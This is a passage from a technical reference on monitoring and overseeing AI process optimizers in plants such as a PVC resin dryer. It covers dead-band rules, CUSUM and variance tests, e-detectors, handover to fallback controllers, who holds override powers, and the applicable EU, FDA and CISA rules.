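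No accident in these records involved the full sequence from noise to overreaction to harm. The strongest evidence is for the danger of restarts and comes from hundreds of accidents, while the evidence on valve damage and hidden alarms comes mainly from individual cases.

### Why the lack of a known case proves little

The surveys are too old to provide much evidence about learned optimizers. HSE's analysis of incidents has not changed since its first edition in 1995, Kister's cases end in the early 2000s, and the French samples end in 2011 and 2012. ENEOS did not begin its first closed-loop run until 2022. More recent cases may be in other public records, such as the reports of the US Chemical Safety Board, the EU's eMARS database of major accidents and the AI Incident Database.

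There are also few deployments that could have produced a case. If a type of accident occurs at random and nobody has seen one in n years of operation, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n a year, at the 95% confidence level. For ENEOS's four years, that limit is one accident every 16 months. Lowering it to one in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years of accident-free operation, such as 300 optimizers running for ten years each. Even that limit would hold only if plants reported every accident and investigators identified the cause correctly.

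Reporting thresholds exclude most of the likely effects of an overreacting controller. The Florida oscillation reached the whole eastern grid but did not qualify as a "categorized event" under NERC's process. NERC investigated it because it had spread so far. If an overreacting controller made a dryer produce more scrap, wear out its valves early and set off extra alarms, only the plant's own records would show it.

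The official cause of a serious accident may be the last fault in the chain. If an optimizer wears out a valve and the valve then sticks, an investigator could reasonably record poor maintenance as the cause. The French ministry notes that ARIA's summaries don't always describe technical causes accurately. The summaries also don't record how many hours similar equipment ran without an accident, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them.

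To attribute an accident to an optimizer reacting to noise, an investigator would need the sensor readings, the optimizer's actions, and the exact version of the policy that was running. The investigator could then run the replay test suggested for the Darmstadt policy to see whether the harmful action depended on noise.

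## What rules should decide when an optimizer acts, holds still or is switched off?

A plant needs rules for whether the optimizer should move now, how far it may move, whether it may keep learning, and whether it should stay in control. One threshold isn't enough for all four decisions. The turbine control in Florida had a threshold for when to move, but nothing made it stop after it repeated the same failed correction 250 times.

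### Whether to move

With a dead band, the controller ignores small errors. Del Castillo and Göb (2019), in *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy*, trace the usual argument for using one to a 1963 paper by Box and Jenkins. The argument assumes that every adjustment costs the same, whatever its size, and that the cost of being off target grows with the square of the deviation. For a process with integrated moving average drift, the cheapest policy is to forecast the next deviation and adjust only if the forecast lies outside a band around the target. The adjustment then cancels the whole forecast deviation.

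The band applies to the forecast, not the latest reading, because the forecast averages out most of the noise. A controller that waits for one extreme reading and then corrects for it in full still passes that reading's noise on to the product.

A band can save many adjustments at little cost. In the drifting dryer where a fifth of each shock stays permanently (L = 0.2), the trade-off is roughly as follows, with the half-width of the band in standard deviations of the shocks:

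| Half-width of the band | Mean readings between adjustments | Extra variance in the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no band) | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 0.4 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 13 | 7% |
| 1.0 | 31 | 20% |

To choose a width, let R be the cost of one adjustment divided by the average cost, per reading, of the scatter that no controller can remove. Unless the band is very narrow, the best half-width is approximately

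half-width = L × [(6R/L²)^(1/4) − 0.58]

If an adjustment costs twice as much as the scatter in one reading, the half-width is 0.72. Doubling the cost of an adjustment widens it only to 0.87, because the half-width grows with the fourth root of that cost, so a rough estimate of the cost is good enough. A plant that can't estimate its costs can choose from a table like the one above. *Choice of Repeated and Bounded Adjustment Schemes* (Luceno, Puig-Pey and Gonzalez, 1996) gives a numerical method for such comparisons, which also covers how often to sample.

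*Dead band adjustment charts with asymmetric off-target costs* points out that the same theory calls for adjusting at every sample when adjustments are free. But few real adjustments are exact. Del Castillo and Göb cite 1993 work by Jensen and Vardeman, which found that adjustment errors justify something like a dead band even if adjusting costs nothing. Suppose a sticky valve lands a random distance from where the controller sends it, with a standard deviation of d. Canceling a forecast deviation of size f removes f² from the expected squared error of the next reading but adds d², so the move reduces that error only if f is larger than d.

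The best band can change during a run and can have different limits on each side. Crowder showed in 1992 that the limits widen toward the end of a production run, because a correction has few readings left in which to recover its cost. An optimizer can therefore leave a larger deviation uncorrected in a dryer that will stop for cleaning in an hour. The two limits may also need to differ if the process drifts steadily in one direction, as a wearing tool does, or if one kind of error costs more. For example, making milk powder too dry only wastes some energy, but powder that is too wet may be unsaleable.

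An optimizer that controls several outputs needs a region instead of a band. Del Castillo and Göb worked out the case of two outputs and two adjustments. They suspected a circle would be the best shape but used a square standing on one corner because it made the calculation manageable. For a dozen outputs, simulating the plant with different thresholds is probably more practical than deriving a formula.

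### Sudden shifts and slow drift

A gain that suits slow drift is too low for a sudden shift. At a gain of 0.2, a shift of five standard deviations takes 11 corrections to fall below half a standard deviation. A permanently higher gain would correct the shift faster but add variance the rest of the time.

Chip factories have dealt with this by giving one controller two modes. *Run by run process control* (Sachs, Hu and Ingolfsson, 1995) describes a controller that adjusts process settings between production runs. Its gradual mode follows slow drift, and its rapid mode responds to sudden shifts, such as those after maintenance. A third component adapts control charts to a process under constant adjustment. On a reactor that grows thin layers of silicon, gradual mode reduced the standard deviation of the average thickness around its target by a factor of 2.7 compared with historical data. Other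 changes since then may explain part of that improvement.

A rapid correction needs an estimate of the shift's size. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* takes one from the CUSUM chart itself. When the high running total exceeds its limit, the estimated average is

target + allowance + (running total/number of readings since the total was last zero)

In a simulated example with a standard deviation of 5, the average rose from 50 to about 56.5 at the eighth reading. The chart signaled at the twelfth reading and estimated the average at 55.2, so an automatic correction would have removed 5.2 of the 6.5 units. The estimate was too low partly because six of the eleven readings it used came from before the shift. Gradual mode can remove the remaining 1.3 or so units.

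### How far to move

A limit on the size of each move can be fairly tight. In the drifting dryer, the best controller's moves have a standard deviation of 0.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks. A limit of 0.6σ per reading would therefore affect only about 0.3% of moves. If a faulty sensor gave a reading 20σ too high, the controller would calculate a move of 4σ, and the limit would cut it to 0.6σ.

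Limiting the size of each adjustment delays the response to real shifts only slightly. Four moves after a 5σ shift, the unlimited controller has about 2.0σ left to correct, while the limited one has 2.6σ left and reaches 2.1σ one reading later. Similarly, *Optimal constrained adjustments for quality control* reports that, unless the limit is severe, a dead band calculated without it is usually nearly as good as one designed for it.

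Small moves can still add up. If a dryer's readings never recovered, as happened with the gas pressure readings in Merrimack Valley, moves of 0.6σ per reading would put the product 30σ off target after 50 readings. The plant therefore also needs to limit how far the optimizer can move a setting from its standard value.

Ordinary drift will eventually push the setting to any such range limit. In the dryer, the setting that cancels the drift wanders with a standard deviation of 0.2σ√n after n readings, which is 2σ after 100 readings and 10σ after 2,500. Reaching the limit is therefore a reason for staff to look for a cause and perhaps choose a new standard setting, but it doesn't prove the optimizer has failed. While the setting is at its limit, the controller has to stop accumulating corrections. Otherwise it builds up a backlog of corrections that it must undo before it can respond to a change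 in the other direction.

### Whether to keep learning

The earlier calculation for test moves can serve as a rule for when to update. The plant adds up the squares of all moves that weren't responses to the readings, including setpoint changes that staff made for other reasons. If the remaining errors are independent, the standard error of the estimated effect is

σ/√(sum of squared moves)

In the resin dryer, where one degree of heat removes 0.01 percentage points of moisture, let σ be 0.02 points. To estimate the effect to within 10%, the standard error must be 0.001 points per degree, so the sum of squared moves has to reach 400 square degrees. That takes 400 one-degree moves or 100 two-degree moves. The optimizer keeps its existing estimate until the sum reaches 400. Unlike the adaptation dead zones described earlier, which block updates when errors are small, this rule blocks updates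 whenever the data can't separate cause from coincidence, even if the errors are large.

Learning also has to stop when a sensor is suspect, when the setting is at a limit, or when staff are investigating an alarm, because the optimizer could learn to treat a fault as normal. A fixed policy also makes monitoring easier. If the policy changes every day, a rise in variance could come from the process or from the latest update, and staff can't tell which from a control chart. Plants can avoid this by collecting data continuously but installing updates as separate versions, each tested before use.

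### What a false alarm costs

Switching an optimizer off is a larger step than skipping one move, so the alarm that triggers it has to be more reliable. The average run length puts a number on that reliability. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives these values for single, independent readings:

| Chart | Readings between false alarms | Readings to detect a shift of 1σ | Readings to detect a shift of 3σ |
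|---|---|---|---|
| Limits at three standard deviations | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| The same CUSUM with a head start | 430 | 6.4 | 1.5 |

Here k is the allowance that the CUSUM chart subtracts at each reading, and h is the limit for its running totals, both measured in standard deviations. With one sample every two hours, the ordinary chart takes almost four days to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the CUSUM takes less than a day and gives fewer false alarms. The ordinary chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so plants often use both.

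The right alarm limit depends on what happens after an alarm. The CUSUM chart at General Electric's resin plant had a limit of about 3.4 standard deviations, which implies a false alarm roughly every 90 batches. That was reasonable because an alarm only started a search for a cause. If each alarm had switched off the algorithm, the reactors would often have lost good control for no reason.

False alarms also add up across a plant. Fifty CUSUM charts with samples every two hours would together produce one about every 19 hours. A false alarm can also come well before the average run length. With limits at three standard deviations, the chance of one within the first 50 readings is 13%.

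These figures assume that engineers know the process's true standard deviation. They usually estimate it from a limited sample, such as 25 groups of four or five readings. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, about one such estimate in ten is more than 10% too low. An estimate exactly 10% too low would reduce the ordinary chart's average run length from 370 to 144. Staff who adjusted the process after each false alarm would be tampering with it. Engineers can widen the limits to allow for the uncertainty. In one example with 100 initial readings, widening a moving-average chart's limits by 15% gave 90% confidence that false alarms would be at least 465 readings apart on average.

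### Testing for extra variance

An overreacting optimizer can keep the average exactly on target, so a chart of the average may miss the problem. A direct test compares the product's recent variance with its normal variance. For 30 independent, normally distributed samples, the steps are:

1. Calculate the sample variance, dividing the sum of squared deviations from the sample average by 29.
2. Divide it by the normal variance, estimated from a long period of good operation.
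3. Raise an alarm if the ratio exceeds 1.71.

If the variance hasn't changed, 29 times the ratio follows a chi-square distribution with 29 degrees of freedom. This exceeds 49.6 only 1% of the time, and 49.6/29 is 1.71. If the true variance has doubled, the alarm sounds whenever a chi-square value exceeds half of 49.6, which happens about 69% of the time. Smaller increases need more samples:

| True increase in variance | Chance of an alarm, 30 samples | Chance of an alarm, 100 samples |
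|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 6% | 17% |
| 50% | 28% | 74% |
| 100% | 69% | 99% |

A single passed test of 30 samples is therefore weak evidence that an optimizer is working well.

A CUSUM chart for variation doesn't require waiting for a complete block. One version, which Hawkins proposed in 1981, takes the square root of the size of each deviation and accumulates the amount by which that root exceeds its usual average. It gives a false alarm about every 251 readings. It detects a 32% increase in the standard deviation after about 34 readings and a 50% increase after about 19, compared with 158 and 103 for an ordinary chart of the same quantity. Fully correcting white noise raises the standard deviation by 41%, which is between those two increases. A shift in the average also sets off this chart, so engineers need to read it alongside a chart of the average.

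Autocorrelation, the tendency of each reading to depend on earlier ones, makes all these tests less reliable. Suppose 80% of each deviation carries over to the next reading. Thirty readings then contain about as much information on the variance as seven independent ones. If engineers measure the variance around a known average and set the limit for a 1% false-alarm rate as if the readings were independent, the actual rate is about 10%.

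Feedback can create such dependence. Singer and Ben-Gal (2007) showed this in *The Funnel Experiment*, using a modified version of Deming's demonstration. Their rule corrected each drop by the average of the last two errors, and they recorded only whether each marble landed above, on or below the target. They fitted a time-series model to the results and charted the residuals. With limits at three standard deviations, 23% of the points gave false alarms. When the spread of the rolls then changed but the average did not, CUSUM and moving-average charts of the average gave no alarm. Three-valued data are a hard case for methods designed for a normal distribution, so most plants would probably see smaller errors.

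Plants can reduce the problem by spacing samples further apart, or by forecasting each reading from earlier ones and testing the forecast errors. They can also set the alarm limit from past data. An engineer divides the readings from last year's good operation into blocks of 30, calculates the variance of each block, and sets the limit at the value that only 1% of the blocks exceeded. This method needs several hundred blocks, but the readings don't have to be independent or normally distributed.

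### Checking after every reading

The variance test's 1% false-alarm rate applies to one block chosen in advance. An operator who repeats the test after every new reading and acts on the first alarm will eventually get a false one, even if the process is running well.

An e-process is a running score designed for continuous checking. The score is never negative, and as long as nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when someone decides to stop. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with €1 and bets that something has changed. If nothing has, the odds are fair or worse, and the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching €100.

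To watch for extra variance, let y be each deviation from target in normal standard deviations, and multiply the score each time by

0.75 + 0.25y²

A reading on target multiplies the score by 0.75, a reading one standard deviation away leaves it unchanged, and a reading three standard deviations away triples it. If the readings are normally distributed and their variance doubles at the start, the score takes a little over 40 readings on average to reach 100. The fixed test would probably have found the problem after 30, so continuous checking is somewhat slower.

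The score also shrinks while the process is quiet, and after months of good operation it would take a long time to recover. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every reading and adding them all together. In this example, the update becomes

new total = (old total + 1) × (0.75 + 0.25y²)

If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 1,000, false alarms will be at least 1,000 readings apart on average. This guarantee holds even if the readings aren't normally distributed or independent, as long as the expected value of y² never exceeds 1, whatever the previous readings were. A strongly autocorrelated process breaks that condition, because one large deviation makes another likely. For such a process, engineers would have to apply the score to the errors of a forecast fitted while the loop was working well.

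These methods still require a description of normal operation. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, removed that requirement for several types of data. Their detector computes a score against every possible stable process and sounds an alarm only when the smallest score is high. For changes in an average, the delay is approximately 2 ln(A)/d² readings, where A is the guaranteed average run length and d is the shift in standard deviations. With A at 465 and a shift of one standard deviation, the delay is about 12 readings, close to the standard CUSUM's 10.4. The approximation holds for a large A and a long stable record before the change, so detection may be slower in a newly started plant.

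### Watching the optimizer's own movements

When a controller compensates for a fault, as General Electric's algorithm did, the compensation shows up in its settings. Vander Wiel and colleagues noted that, with a fixed and known control rule, the settings and the product readings contain the same information, so they needed to chart only one of them. A neural network with many inputs, or one that hits its limits, offers no such shortcut, and the plant has to monitor both:

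| Product variance | Optimizer's movement | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | High | It is compensating for a real disturbance, or making needless moves that the process absorbs |
| High | High | It is overreacting, a sensor has become noisier, or the disturbance has grown |
| High | Normal | It can't see or correct the disturbance, or a valve isn't following its commands |

The pattern of the movements can help separate these explanations. In *Controller Performance Assessment in Set Point Tracking and Regulatory Control*, Thornhill, Huang and Shah (2003) calculated the correlation between a signal and its latest change. It is 0.71 for white noise and close to zero for a slow, smooth cycle. They used 0.41, the value for an equal mixture of the two, as the dividing line. In tests on a pilot-scale tank, retuning a controller brought the correlation for its output below 0.41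 with little effect on how well it held the tank steady. The calmer movement also means less valve wear.

The same measure gives a rough test for noise-chasing. When a controller correctly follows permanent drift, its setting wanders, so the correlation is near zero. When a controller corrects a fraction g of white noise, the correlation is √(g/2), or 0.71 at full correction (g = 1). At g = 0.2 it is only 0.32, so the test would miss mild overreaction.

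Many large sites already collect the necessary data. IEEE Control Systems Society's *Controller Performance Monitoring* reports that by 2014 the chemical company BASF was monitoring more than 30,000 loops at its Ludwigshafen site, and Saudi Aramco about 15,000 across its facilities. Such monitoring systems often use benchmarks like the Harris index, and a plant could have them track the movement of its AI optimizers too.

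### Handing over without causing a new problem

Suppose an optimizer has raised the resin dryer's temperature by 6 degrees to compensate for drift. If the fallback controller starts from the standard temperature, it removes those 6 degrees at once, and the moisture jumps by 0.06 points, or three standard deviations. At a gain of 0.2, the fallback would need about 20 hours to correct most of the jump. The usual remedy is to start the fallback from the heater's actual setting. But if the optimizer has driven the heater to a bad setting, it is better to return to a known safe setting in small steps.

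The fallback also needs to account for recent adjustments. General Electric's team had one rule for batches where the last laboratory result arrived on time and another for late results. Each rule was designed as if the same rule had also set the previous dose of catalyst. Vander Wiel and colleagues showed that simply switching from the late rule to the on-time rule would add error to the next batch. With their settings, the variance of that batch would have risen by only about 1.6%. They avoided this increase by keeping a running forecast of the disturbance that accounted for the dose the reactor had actually received.

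A fallback controller can also perform worse than the optimizer it replaces. Suppose the fallback's variance is 1.5 times the optimizer's usual variance, and 30 samples under the optimizer show a variance 1.8 times its usual level. That exceeds the alarm limit of 1.71, but the 95% lower bound for the true ratio is only 1.23, so the optimizer may still be doing better than the fallback would. If the feed has become more variable, both controllers will do worse than usual. Plant staff therefore have to compare the optimizer with the fallback's likely performance under current conditions, and regular on-off trials keep that comparison up to date.

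Switching to another controller doesn't help if both use the same faulty sensor. When a sensor may be faulty, holding the setting steady is safer for a while. In the dryer with L = 0.2, a process that starts on target has only 20% more variance by the sixth reading of a hold. The drift keeps growing after that, so the hold needs a time limit.

Switching repeatedly between the optimizer and the fallback can do more harm than running either one alone, because each handover can disturb the process and trigger the next alarm. The absence of an alarm must therefore not be enough to switch the optimizer back on. Good product made under the fallback shows only that the fallback works, not that anyone has fixed the optimizer.

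When the optimizer resumes, a head start can make its chart more sensitive for a while by starting both CUSUM totals at half the alarm limit instead of zero. The totals soon fall back toward zero if the process is on target. If it is still off by one standard deviation, the chart signals after 6.4 readings on average instead of 10.4.

### A rule set for the PVC resin dryer

The following rules for the resin dryer are original to this reference, and no plant has tested them. They assume a moisture target of 0.20%, one laboratory sample every two hours, permanent drift with L = 0.2, and shocks with a standard deviation of 0.02 points. Raising the temperature by one degree removes 0.01 points of moisture before the next sample. The optimizer proposes temperatures, and a simple program applies the rules.

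1. **Moving.** After each sample, the program updates a forecast of the next deviation with a gain of 0.2. It allows a move only if the forecast is more than 0.008 points from target. With moves that cancel the forecast, this means about one move every 14 hours and 3% more variance than constant adjustment.
2. **Distance.** No move may exceed 2 degrees, and the heater must stay within 10 degrees of its standard setting. Ordinary drift will reach that range limit about once every eight weeks, and staff then look for a cause before choosing a new standard setting.
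3. **Learning.** The policy stays frozen. Engineers may re-estimate the effect of heat once independent test moves add up to 400 square degrees. With one-degree tests at every sample, that takes 33 days and adds 25% to the variance, so they would do it rarely.
4. **Suspect measurements.** If a repeat test contradicts the laboratory result, or four 2-degree moves in one direction change the moisture by less than 0.02 points, the program holds the heater still for at most 12 hours. An operator checks the sample, the laboratory and the heater, and takes over if the cause is still unknown.
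5. **Warning.** A CUSUM chart tracks the average moisture, and Hawkins's chart tracks its variation. The program also counts the moves the optimizer requests, including those it blocks. An alarm on either chart, or more than ten requests in 30 samples, calls an engineer but doesn't switch the optimizer off.
6. **Handover.** After an alarm on the variation chart, the program applies the variance test to the next 30 samples. If the ratio exceeds 1.71, the fallback takes over from the heater's present setting. If the ratio is lower but the chart is still above its limit, the program tests another 30 samples.
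7. **Return.** The optimizer stays off for at least three days. It returns only after an engineer has found the cause or ruled out a fault, and has replayed recent data through the frozen policy. The CUSUM chart for the average restarts with a head start. After a second handover within 90 days, the optimizer stays off until its designers have reviewed it.

False alarms on the variation chart would occur about every three weeks. Because only about 1% of them would pass the variance test, the fallback would take over unnecessarily about once in six years. But if the optimizer began to double the variance, the chart and the test together would need about 68 samples, or almost six days, to detect it. An online moisture meter that gave an independent reading every ten minutes would reduce that to about 11 hours, which would probably help this dryer more than refining the limits further.

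## Who should oversee an optimizer, and what do the rules require?

The rules for the resin dryer leave several decisions to people, such as when to take over from the optimizer and when to let it resume control. But people react to noise too, so a supervisor who overrides an optimizer after one bad reading can make the same mistake they are supposed to prevent.

### When supervisors overreact

Suppose the optimizer runs the drifting dryer at its best gain of 0.2, and one moisture reading is 2.5 standard deviations too high by chance. The optimizer makes a small correction, but an operator thinks it is too small and adds enough heat to remove the whole error. The next reading is 2.5 standard deviations too low on average, and the optimizer removes only a fifth of the remaining offset at each step. Unless someone reverses it, the override adds as much squared error as 17 ordinary readings.

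An unneeded override can also look like a success. About 99% of this dryer's readings are within 2.5 standard deviations of the target. If the operator switches the optimizer off after the bad reading and leaves the heat alone, the next reading will almost certainly be better. That reading would also have been better with the optimizer on, but the operator doesn't see that.

Experiments suggest that people give up on software quickly after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

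The size of an override also matters. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies, where staff could adjust the software's figures. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Staff probably made many of the large changes because they knew something the software didn't, such as the date of a promotion. An operator who has just seen a new raw material arrive has the same kind of advantage, which a high reading alone doesn't provide.

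Discouraging all overrides would be a mistake, because most monitoring errors in the French accident survey involved operators who did nothing or acted too late.

Approving each action separately does not solve the problem either. In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, November 2026), the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing problems. Quality staff approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. Only a review of several months of ratings showed that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high-risk. Its training data came from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. An overreacting optimizer would be just as hard to catch one move at a time, because each move is in the right direction for the latest reading.

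### Alarms and lost practice

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further errors. It advises plants to compare the expected number of false alarms with how often real faults occur.

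For the resin dryer, the chart that tracks variation would give about 17 false alarms a year. If the optimizer develops one real fault a year, only one alarm in 18 would be genuine, and operators would soon learn to ignore them. The follow-up variance test would confirm only about one false alarm every six years. If it eventually caught every real fault, about six in seven handovers to the fallback controller would be justified. Operators therefore need to hear only about alarms that the test confirms.

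CISA also warned that operators can lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. ENEOS's operators, for example, no longer make the valve adjustments they used to repeat all day.

Evidence from aviation suggests that automation may weaken diagnostic skills more than manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still flew well by hand, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. Plant operators may differ, but drills that include a faulty sensor would probably be more useful than practice moving valves by hand.

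### Dividing the authority

A plant can reduce these errors by giving different people different powers over the optimizer:

| Power | Who holds it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the optimizer or hold its settings | Operators | At any time, without permission |
| Change its limits, update it or restart it | Process engineers | With a written reason and a test |
| Judge whether it adds variance | Quality staff | Using measurements the optimizer doesn't use |
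| Shut the plant down at a safety limit | Independent safety system | Using sensors and logic the optimizer can't alter |

Operators need to be able to stop the optimizer without asking permission, because waiting could prolong an event like the oscillation in Florida. But they should not make their own corrections while it is running, because their gain is added to the optimizer's. If an operator fully corrects every error while the optimizer corrects a fifth of it, the total gain is 1.2. In the drifting dryer, that raises the variance to 2.04 times the minimum, compared with 1.64 times if the operator made the same corrections alone.

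Engineers and the software's supplier can change the limits, but neither should do so during an incident, when the latest readings are likely to have too much influence. CISA advises plants to negotiate contracts that say when the plant can disable AI features and that give operators control over doing so.

Quality staff are better placed to judge variance than the team that installed the optimizer, because that team may have promised an energy saving. Quality staff can also monitor how often operators stop the software. Suppose each crew stops it twice a month on average, and the stops occur independently. A crew then has a 14% chance of four or more stops in a month, so a manager who reprimands a crew for four would be reacting to noise. The chance of eight or more is about one in 900, so eight stops would justify asking the crew what it has seen.

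### Standards and laws on safety

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission cover the independent safety system. IEC 61508 (last revised in 2010) applies to electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 (second edition, 2016) applies to those in process plants. Both are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. They set reliability targets for safety functions, such as closing a fuel valve at a temperature limit. In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the commission advised against using AI for fault correction in safety software at the three highest of its four integrity levels.

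An optimizer is normally part of the ordinary control system. If it only makes the resin more variable, neither standard requires anyone to test for that. But if it also triggers more shutdowns, IEC 61511 requires the plant to compare how often each safety function acts with the rate assumed in its risk assessment. If the standard deviation rose by 10% in the earlier shutdown example, the plant should eventually discover the problem through this comparison, but it would have a 50% chance of seeing no reading above the limit in the first six months.

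The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It has special requirements for "self-evolving" behavior, meaning behavior that changes through machine learning. If self-evolving software performs a safety function, such as stopping a press when a hand comes too close, an independent body has to assess it before sale. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings of a safety function in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. These requirements don't cover an optimizer that harms only product quality.

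Most requirements in the EU AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in certain products and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. In July 2026, the EU narrowed the meaning of a safety component. Under recital 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, software has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended solely for performance optimization, automation or quality control unrelated to safety does not qualify.

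That exclusion covers most AI optimizers. However, recitals guide how a law is interpreted and are not binding. The original definition also included components whose failure endangers people or property, so a plant whose optimizer could cause an accident should check the amended definition before assuming the exclusion applies.

The amendment also changed the timetable. According to the National Law Review, the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives a 12-month delay, to 2 August 2028.

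The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but the European Commission can add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation instead, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Until it does, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

### Guidance on performance and quality

The guidance from CISA and its partners covers performance as well as safety, so it can apply to an optimizer that harms only quality. It is voluntary and addresses owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies advise them to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems but give no values. They mention statistical process control only in an example, as a way to find unusual predictions from software that predicts maintenance needs. They do not ask plants to test whether AI control makes a product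 more variable.

CISA also recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. A person could review the resin dryer's moves, which come hours apart, but a controller like Petersen's acts every 20 seconds, or 4,320 times a day. For AI that actively changes control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring in a person, which is more practical at that speed.

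The US drug regulator, the FDA, gives the clearest official warning about tampering. Its *Process Validation* (2011) states that procedures for analyzing production data "should guard against overreaction to individual events" and against failure to detect unintended variability, which are Shewhart's two mistakes. It also recommends that a statistician, or someone with adequate training in statistical process control, develop the methods.

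PDA Letter, a magazine for drug manufacturers, describes how one team applied this advice. The team calls a point outside the control limits a "yellow flag" and has worked on decision trees for responding to such points. Specification failures go to a separate, formal investigation.

The 2011 guidance isn't binding, but some of the regulations behind it are. US drug manufacturers must monitor processes that could make a product more variable. Where possible, they must base their limits for material in production on earlier estimates of the process's average and variability. An optimizer that reduces the quality of a drug therefore falls within these rules even if it creates no safety hazard in the factory. A manufacturer that followed the rules carefully would probably notice if the variance doubled, but it doesn't have to compare the variance with the optimizer on and off.

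The FDA also requires a manufacturer's quality unit to approve planned changes to the process, which can include new setpoints, before they take effect. Approving each change separately would be impractical for an optimizer that moves a setpoint every hour. But the agency accepts control loops that adjust conditions automatically, and asks manufacturers to focus on the measurement system and the loop when they design and qualify such a process. The quality unit could reasonably approve the optimizer and its permitted range once, and review them again whenever either changes.

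### Europe's draft rules for AI in medicine manufacturing

European regulators have drafted more specific requirements in *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international association of medicine inspectorates. The annex would add a chapter on AI to the EU's rules for making medicines. The European Commission and PIC/S consulted on the draft from July to October 2025 and received about 1,300 comments. It was still a draft in early November 2026, when Pharmaceutical Online reported that regulators expected to finish it by the end of the year.

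The draft covers AI with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, so it could apply to an optimizer whose only harm is making a medicine more variable. In these critical uses, it allows only static models, which don't learn during use, that always give the same output for the same input. That excludes a language model that can give different answers to the same prompt, but a reinforcement-learning policy could meet both conditions if engineers froze it and turned off its random exploration.

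However, a frozen, fully predictable controller can still overreact to noise.

The draft's "No decrease" clause comes closer to a test for added variance. An AI model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer needs to know how well that process performed. If the manufacturer chooses variance as its measure, an optimizer that increases variance will fail. But the draft doesn't require that measure, and the examples it gives are for models that sort products into categories such as "accept" and "reject".

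The clause is also easy to satisfy if the old process was poorly controlled. At General Electric's resin plant, an optimizer only slightly better than the operators would have satisfied it, although the team's simple algorithm would probably have done much better.

The draft's tests rely on stored data that developers have not used for training. Testers can use this data to measure how strongly a frozen policy responds to a reading, but not how much variance the policy adds, because in closed loop each action changes the readings that follow. Measuring added variance requires a simulation with realistic noise or a plant trial that switches the optimizer on and off.

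Under the draft, manufacturers should monitor a model's performance once it is in use and check whether its inputs have drifted from the conditions it was tested for. If a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it has to monitor that person's performance as it would any other manual process. Records of which recommendations the person accepted or rejected would help with this.

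The rules compare as follows in December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Covers an optimizer that only reduces quality? | Requires a test for added variance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | In use; voluntary unless required by law or contract | No | No, but plants must track how often safety functions act |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Generally no | No |
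| CISA guidance | Published December 2025; voluntary | Yes, in critical infrastructure | No |
| FDA guidance | Final since 2011; nonbinding, but based on binding regulations | Yes, in drug manufacturing | No specific test, but manufacturers must monitor variability |
| Draft Annex 22 | Not yet final at last report | Yes, if it directly affects a medicine's quality | Only if the manufacturer chooses variance as a measure |

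A maker of PVC resin or milk powder would therefore usually have to set its own test for added variance.

### Should the model stay frozen?

A test result applies only to the version of the policy the plant tested. With one sample every two hours, the 30-sample variance test takes two and a half days. If the resin dryer's policy changed every night, no version would last long enough to complete the test. Freezing the policy also removes the risk that noise will gradually raise its gain, as happened in early adaptive controllers.

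The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry group, asked for more freedom in its October 2025 comments on the draft. ISPE (2025) argued that excluding models that learn during use would restrict innovation, and that regulators should allow them in critical applications if manufacturers evaluate them rigorously and justify the risk. It also objected to dividing uses into critical and non-critical, because risk is a matter of degree.

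A stronger technical objection is that a frozen model loses accuracy as the plant ages. Heat exchangers collect deposits, catalysts lose activity and valves wear. CISA lists this loss of accuracy among the main risks of industrial AI and recommends that plants regularly update and validate their models.

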